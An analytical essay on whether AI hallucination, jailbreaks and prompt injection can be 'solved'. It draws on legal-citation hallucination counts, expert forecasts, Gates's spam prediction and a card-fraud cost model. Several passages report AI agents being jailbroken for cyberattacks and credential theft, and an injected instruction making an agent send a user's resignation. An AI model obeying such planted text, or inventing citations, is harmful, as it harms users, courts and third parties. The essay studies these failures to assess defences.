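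The database had 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Earlier counts come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database itself, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases in the database |
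|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total can only rise, so the number of new cases is more informative. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

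Some of the decline may disappear as more cases are added. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over roughly the same period. The other 230 or so are presumably older cases that Charlotin found late. He will probably find more from the summer and autumn of 2026 too, and only 86 more would bring the third quarter level with the first.

Most American cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 1,492 cases in October 2026, of which 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* mentions the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell, so the problem isn't confined to small practices.

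Courts often respond with no more than a warning. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204; these sums include opponents' legal costs as well as penalties. One federal judge went further, barring a lawyer from the case and ordering a payment of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

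Other people can suffer as well. In spring 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist. Georgia's supreme court set aside a trial court's order in a case where, according to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge used AI.

### Why people still file them

Anyone can check whether an American case exists by using a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, which compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Lawyers have also had plenty of warning. A New York case made headlines around the world in 2023, and Willison expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Pfefferkorn writes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that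 the problem has continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

Most of a model's citations are real. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT. The rate of false citations fell sharply after GPT-3.5 but then stopped improving. It was 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, though newer models may do better.

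At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one that is false. But a lawyer who checks three at random has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then trust the rest. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, which gives each document more chances to contain an error.

Lawyers have fairly weak incentives to check everything. If a full check takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300, and the lawyer would pay the median $3,000 for a false citation, the check is financially worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is above 10 per cent. Lawyers also have reputations to protect, but much of the burden of a false citation falls on the judge and the other side, who have to search for a case that doesn't exist.

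People without lawyers often find checking citations harder. Many court opinions are available only through paid services, and Liu and colleagues point out that courts' guides for these litigants don't mention hallucination. Lawyers who pay for specialist tools may trust them too much. LexisNexis and other suppliers advertised hallucination-free citations, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Charlotin's database lists LexisNexis products in two cases from April 2026 in which lawyers had to pay $2,500 each for invented citations.

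In all these explanations, a remedy exists but each person has to remember to use it every time, as was true of SQL injection before Google changed its tools. Courts are mostly adding more rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to court rules requiring verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A court could instead have its electronic filing system look up every citation and send any document with a citation it can't find to a clerk for review.

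A check that a source exists would miss false accounts of real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from genuine decisions. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

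### Incidents compared with use

Lawyers and litigants have also started using AI much more. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of examined complaints showing signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The researchers warn that such estimates are fragile. One detector classed from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints as written by AI, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own method on filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI had almost certainly been used.

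Surveys also show AI use growing. In one cited by Hicks, 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. But counting users doesn't show how many filings they write with AI. Both incidents and use have grown several times over since 2023, and neither is measured precisely enough to show whether an AI-assisted filing is now more or less likely to contain an invented case.

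Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Clio makes a similar point by comparing them with roughly 200 million filings. But it adds that the true number of invented citations is almost certainly higher, and that most of those filings may not have involved AI. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) also describes under-reporting as likely.

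The database over-represents places where decisions are easy to find, which is partly why the United States has about two thirds of the entries. By comparison, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October. Publicity also biases the counts, because judges who have read about invented citations are more likely to look for them. The counts could therefore have risen faster in 2025 than the errors did.

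Scientific papers provide a better measure because researchers can check every reference, not just the ones that somebody complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that nonexistent references rose sharply after language models became widely used. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. That is at least 0.13 per cent of that year's references, and probably much more, because the 111 million include references from earlier years. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references. If courts miss a similar share, Charlotin's 2,334 cases are a small part of the total.

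### Misuse of models and its effect on releases

Jailbreaks are the least publicly documented of the three failures. Usually only the developer can see what a user asked and how the model replied, and the developer decides what to publish. When a criminal runs a downloaded model, nobody else sees the conversation.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it to attack about 30 organisations, breaking into a few of them. Claude also hallucinated during the attacks, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

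Criminals have used AI agents in later attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attack in September. In December, the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). An attack by an AI agent isn't necessarily evidence of a jailbreak, because the attacker may have used a model without safeguards or asked only for steps that looked harmless individually.

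Jailbreaks have affected releases even when no serious harm was recorded. The bypass that led to Claude Fable 5's temporary withdrawal came from researchers, not criminals. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. People with harmless uses for the new models also have to wait, and incident counts don't include that delay.

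## What experts have predicted, and how earlier predictions fared

Most specialists who have spoken publicly about prompt injection expect it to last, including some who sell products exposed to it. In OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, an AI agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the company was optimistic that it could keep reducing the real-world risk.

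OpenAI bases its optimism on an automated attacker, a model that proposes an attack, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the real agent to resist the attacks that worked. Outsiders can't see that reasoning and usually have less computing power, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do. In one test, an agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but the attacker got it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

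OpenAI wants people to use Atlas, so its admission that the problem will probably last is more convincing than its reassurance. But the admission also has some value to the company, because customers who have read the warning have weaker grounds to complain. The reassurance is also hard to check, because OpenAI gave no success rate for attacks before or after its latest update, and no target or date.

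In August 2025 Schneier wrote of prompt injection that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). David C of the NCSC warned that December that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Mick McNeil, the head of an AI vendor, said that "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

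*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026. Fogel works for Pillar Security, and security companies benefit when customers worry. But he was describing the present, and his advice to focus on containing attacks applies only until models and the software around them can enforce firm limits on privileges.

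Fogel also doubted some popular ways of containing attacks. Willison had warned against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, all at once. Meta turned this into a "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of the three in any session without human approval. Fogel considered the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two. He added that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, since the agent already had permission to run everything the attacker needed.

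These speakers have different interests, which makes their agreement more persuasive. But several of them rely on the same argument, that a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. If someone found a way to enforce a boundary between the two, they would all be wrong.

Anthropic called full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" in June 2026, while Gleave of FAR.AI has become more hopeful about defences against misuse. The two views are compatible, since a defence can have weaknesses and still stop most people.

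### A survey and a poll

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers about hallucination and related problems for a report it published in March 2025. About 60 per cent disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents in total (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

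That is a large group, but the published summary doesn't define "soon" or "solved", so someone who expected a few errors to remain for ever and someone who expected no progress could both have disagreed. Some respondents objected to the goal itself and wanted researchers to work on reducing risk. Most (59 per cent) also agreed that trustworthiness, as currently formulated, is ill-defined, which makes it hard to say when anyone has solved it.

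In a smaller poll, *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 people, most of them machine-learning security researchers, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. About half named a coding agent tricked into writing malicious code, about half named the theft of private data, and some named both. Five thought it wouldn't be that bad. Their reasons included that attackers had easier methods and that people wouldn't yet trust agents with anything important.

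Only one person in the poll mentioned defences. Jagielski read this as an unspoken forecast that nobody would solve the problem in 2025, but noted that people could have given the same answers even if they expected one company to find a complete defence, because the worst attack of the year would probably hit a poorly defended system. The forecast was right in any case. Later that year Carlini and Nasr, who both took part in the poll, helped break 12 published defences.

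Two participants made checkable predictions. Yiming Zhang guessed that prompt injection would cause less than $10 million in damage by the end of 2025. Juliette Pluto predicted that no indirect prompt injection "in the wild" would be reported in two major publications. Zhang may well have been right, because most prominent attacks from that period were demonstrations by researchers. But some thefts could have gone unnoticed, and nobody has a reliable total.

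The 22 answers are also not fully independent, because 16 of the participants worked at ETH Zurich, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and many had written papers together.

### Gates on spam

Older predictions can be checked because their dates have passed. On 23 January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* describes three remedies he was considering. The sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could manage, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that took a little time. Gates had most faith in the third, in which a stranger would promise a small payment and lose it if the recipient didn't want the message.

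Gates was right that spam was profitable because sending it cost almost nothing, but his remedies were weaker than his diagnosis. If each message required ten seconds of calculation, a mailing of 350 million messages would keep one computer busy for 111 years, but a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers could finish in four days and leave their owners to pay for the electricity. Spammers were already using hijacked computers. Salon's *How Microsoft is losing the war on spam* (2005) cites an estimate that more than 60 per cent of junk email came from hijacked home computers.

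Business interests also hindered efforts to stop spam. In 2004 an international group was close to agreeing on a standard for verifying senders, based on Microsoft's technology. Some members balked when they learned that Microsoft had applied for a patent on it, and the group broke up in September without an agreement. Microsoft had also refused to let people with pirated copies of Windows install a major security update. This protected its sales but left more computers for spammers to hijack.

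Microsoft gradually lowered its goal for reducing spam. Within days of the speech, a spokesman promised only "a very manageable level" of spam, according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*. By January 2005, the company aimed to "contain" it. A year later, Ryan Hamlin, who ran Microsoft's anti-spam programmes, argued that solving spam meant making its effect on inboxes minor, and that by this standard Gates's prediction had come true for people who used good filters (Slashdot's *Has Microsoft 'Solved' Spam?* (2006)).

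Companies that sold email security disagreed. "Gates' prediction has not come true," Scott Chasin of MX Logic said in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* says Microsoft later reported that spam made up 97 per cent of all email. That figure doesn't contradict Hamlin, because it covers email sent, while he was talking about email that reached the inbox.

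The best forecast in Salon's article came from Joe Stewart, a security researcher, who put the chance of a spam-free internet by 2006 at "next to zero". He reasoned that spammers were making too much money to give up, which still explains why they haven't.

### Altman, Suleyman and their critics

In June 2023, at a university in Delhi, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about hallucination. Altman said he expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*).

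Altman's two years ended in June 2025. That month, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that hallucinations were still embarrassing users, and Charlotin's database of court cases was growing quickly. So Altman was wrong that people would stop talking about them. Models had improved, but his prediction of "a much, much better place" is too vague to judge.

Also in June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the industry, offered to bet him $25,000. In a post that appears in Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Marcus says Suleyman then explained that a model could be wrong 20 per cent of the time and still meet his definition.

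The two sides can't settle their disagreement with a 20 per cent threshold unless they also agree on the questions. In late 2025, Suleyman would have won easily on Vectara's test of short summaries but lost on Artificial Analysis's harder questions.

Crovitz predicted that in 2024 models would "begin to stop" making things up. He had a commercial reason for optimism, since he is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft to make Microsoft's chatbot more accurate. His prediction was also so weak that almost any improvement would confirm it.

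The pessimists' record is mixed. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that hallucination "isn't fixable" because of a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. Models do still hallucinate. Bender also expected the remaining errors to be harder for readers to notice, which fits the legal research tools that cite real cases but misstate the rulings. But her claim that a model's text, when correct, is correct "by chance" is hard to reconcile with a model such as Gemini 4 Argon, which usually declines to answer when it would be wrong.

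Two less dramatic forecasts in the same article have done better. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, expected there would always be "some rate" of error. Shane Orlick, whose company Jasper sells writing tools built on other firms' models, doubted that models would ever be perfect but thought they would probably keep improving. Neither gave a date or a number, so their forecasts were much harder to prove wrong than Altman's or Suleyman's.

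A pessimistic forecast can also fail when its main premise is true. Memory errors in Android fell sharply once Google wrote more of its new code in safer languages, even though it left most of the old C and C++ code alone. In 2018 someone could reasonably have argued that most of these errors would remain because nobody was going to rewrite millions of lines of code. Someone making an equally reasonable argument about language models could also overlook a way around the obstacle.

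### Losses low enough to accept

Much of the argument over whether a failure is "solved" is about what the word means. Schneier's point is that attacks can still succeed. OpenAI agrees but predicts that they will do less harm. Hamlin and Chasin could have agreed on all the facts about spam and still disagreed about whether Gates was right.

Card payments show how the looser standard works. A bank could stop nearly all card fraud by refusing every payment that looked slightly unusual, but it would annoy its customers and lose their business. It therefore has reason to keep this sum as low as possible:

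total cost = fraud losses + spending on prevention + cost of refusing honest payments

Once an extra dollar spent on prevention saves the bank less than a dollar, the bank does better to accept the remaining fraud. It can refund the victims and recover the money through fees. Fraudsters still succeed, but most cardholders have little reason to care. The MLST podcast interview *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* makes the more general point that people already live with insecure systems in ordinary security.

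Some uses of AI agents could meet this standard. Suppose a company's agents pay a million bills a month, averaging $100 each, and planted instructions divert one payment in 10,000. The company loses $10,000 a month on $100 million of payments, or one cent in every $100. It could insure against the loss or add it to its prices.

This calculation works only because each loss is small and a refund repairs it. If one of those 100 attacks copies every customer's medical records, a refund can't make them private again. The card-fraud standard is even less suitable for jailbreaks that help someone build a biological weapon, because a single success could outweigh any number of harmless failures. An invented citation in a draft is closer to card fraud, if someone catches it before it reaches a judge.

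It also matters who pays for failures. Banks choose how much card fraud to tolerate and bear much of the cost if they choose badly, which gives them an incentive to choose well. They would keep that incentive if they remained accountable for their AI agents, as McNeil thinks they do, though this view also suits a vendor that wants to avoid liability. A person whose assistant sends the wrong file to a stranger may have nobody to claim compensation from.

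OpenAI offers another standard, that users should be able to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Employers accept that even such a colleague occasionally falls for a good forgery. But millions of users may rely on copies of the same agent, and a trick that fools one copy will often fool the others, so an agent as careful as a good employee could still cause much larger losses.

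Some of the disagreement is about facts. Zhang and the other unworried participants in Jagielski's poll expected attackers to find little worth stealing in 2025, while several of their colleagues expected serious thefts. Measuring losses can settle such questions, but that would first require better records.

### How much these predictions can show

Gates, Altman and Suleyman each predicted a large improvement by a given date, and on a plain reading all three were wrong. If these were three independent forecasts drawn at random, the true success rate for such forecasts could be as high as 63 per cent, by the same calculation as for the past failures. Altman and Suleyman spoke about the same technology in the same month, and counting their forecasts as one raises the limit to 78 per cent.

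The three misses aren't a random sample either, because people enjoy repeating a famous person's mistake. Suppose half of all such forecasts come true, but people remember the failures ten times as often. Ten out of every eleven remembered forecasts would then be failures, and any three of them would have about a 75 per cent chance of all being failures. The three misses are therefore almost no evidence that optimists are usually wrong. They are better evidence that people tend to loosen the meaning of "solved" as the deadline approaches, since that happened with Gates's forecast and, if Marcus's account is right, with Suleyman's within days or weeks.

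Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people make confident claims about AI that nothing could refute. He put together about 30 questions with definite answers and asked readers to attach probabilities to them, with yearly reminders until 2030 of what they had said. One common way to score such a forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who had given Gates's prediction a 90 per cent chance would have scored 0.81, and someone who gave it 5 per cent would have scored 0.0025. A single score may be luck, but an average over dozens of questions starts to show whose judgement deserves trust.

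A question of this kind about prompt injection could be whether, by the end of 2028, adaptive attackers allowed 100 attempts per task will hijack the best commercial coding agent on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. The forecasters would have to agree beforehand on the tasks, the attackers' budget and who runs the test. They would also have to set a minimum score on ordinary work, because otherwise an agent that refused every task would pass.
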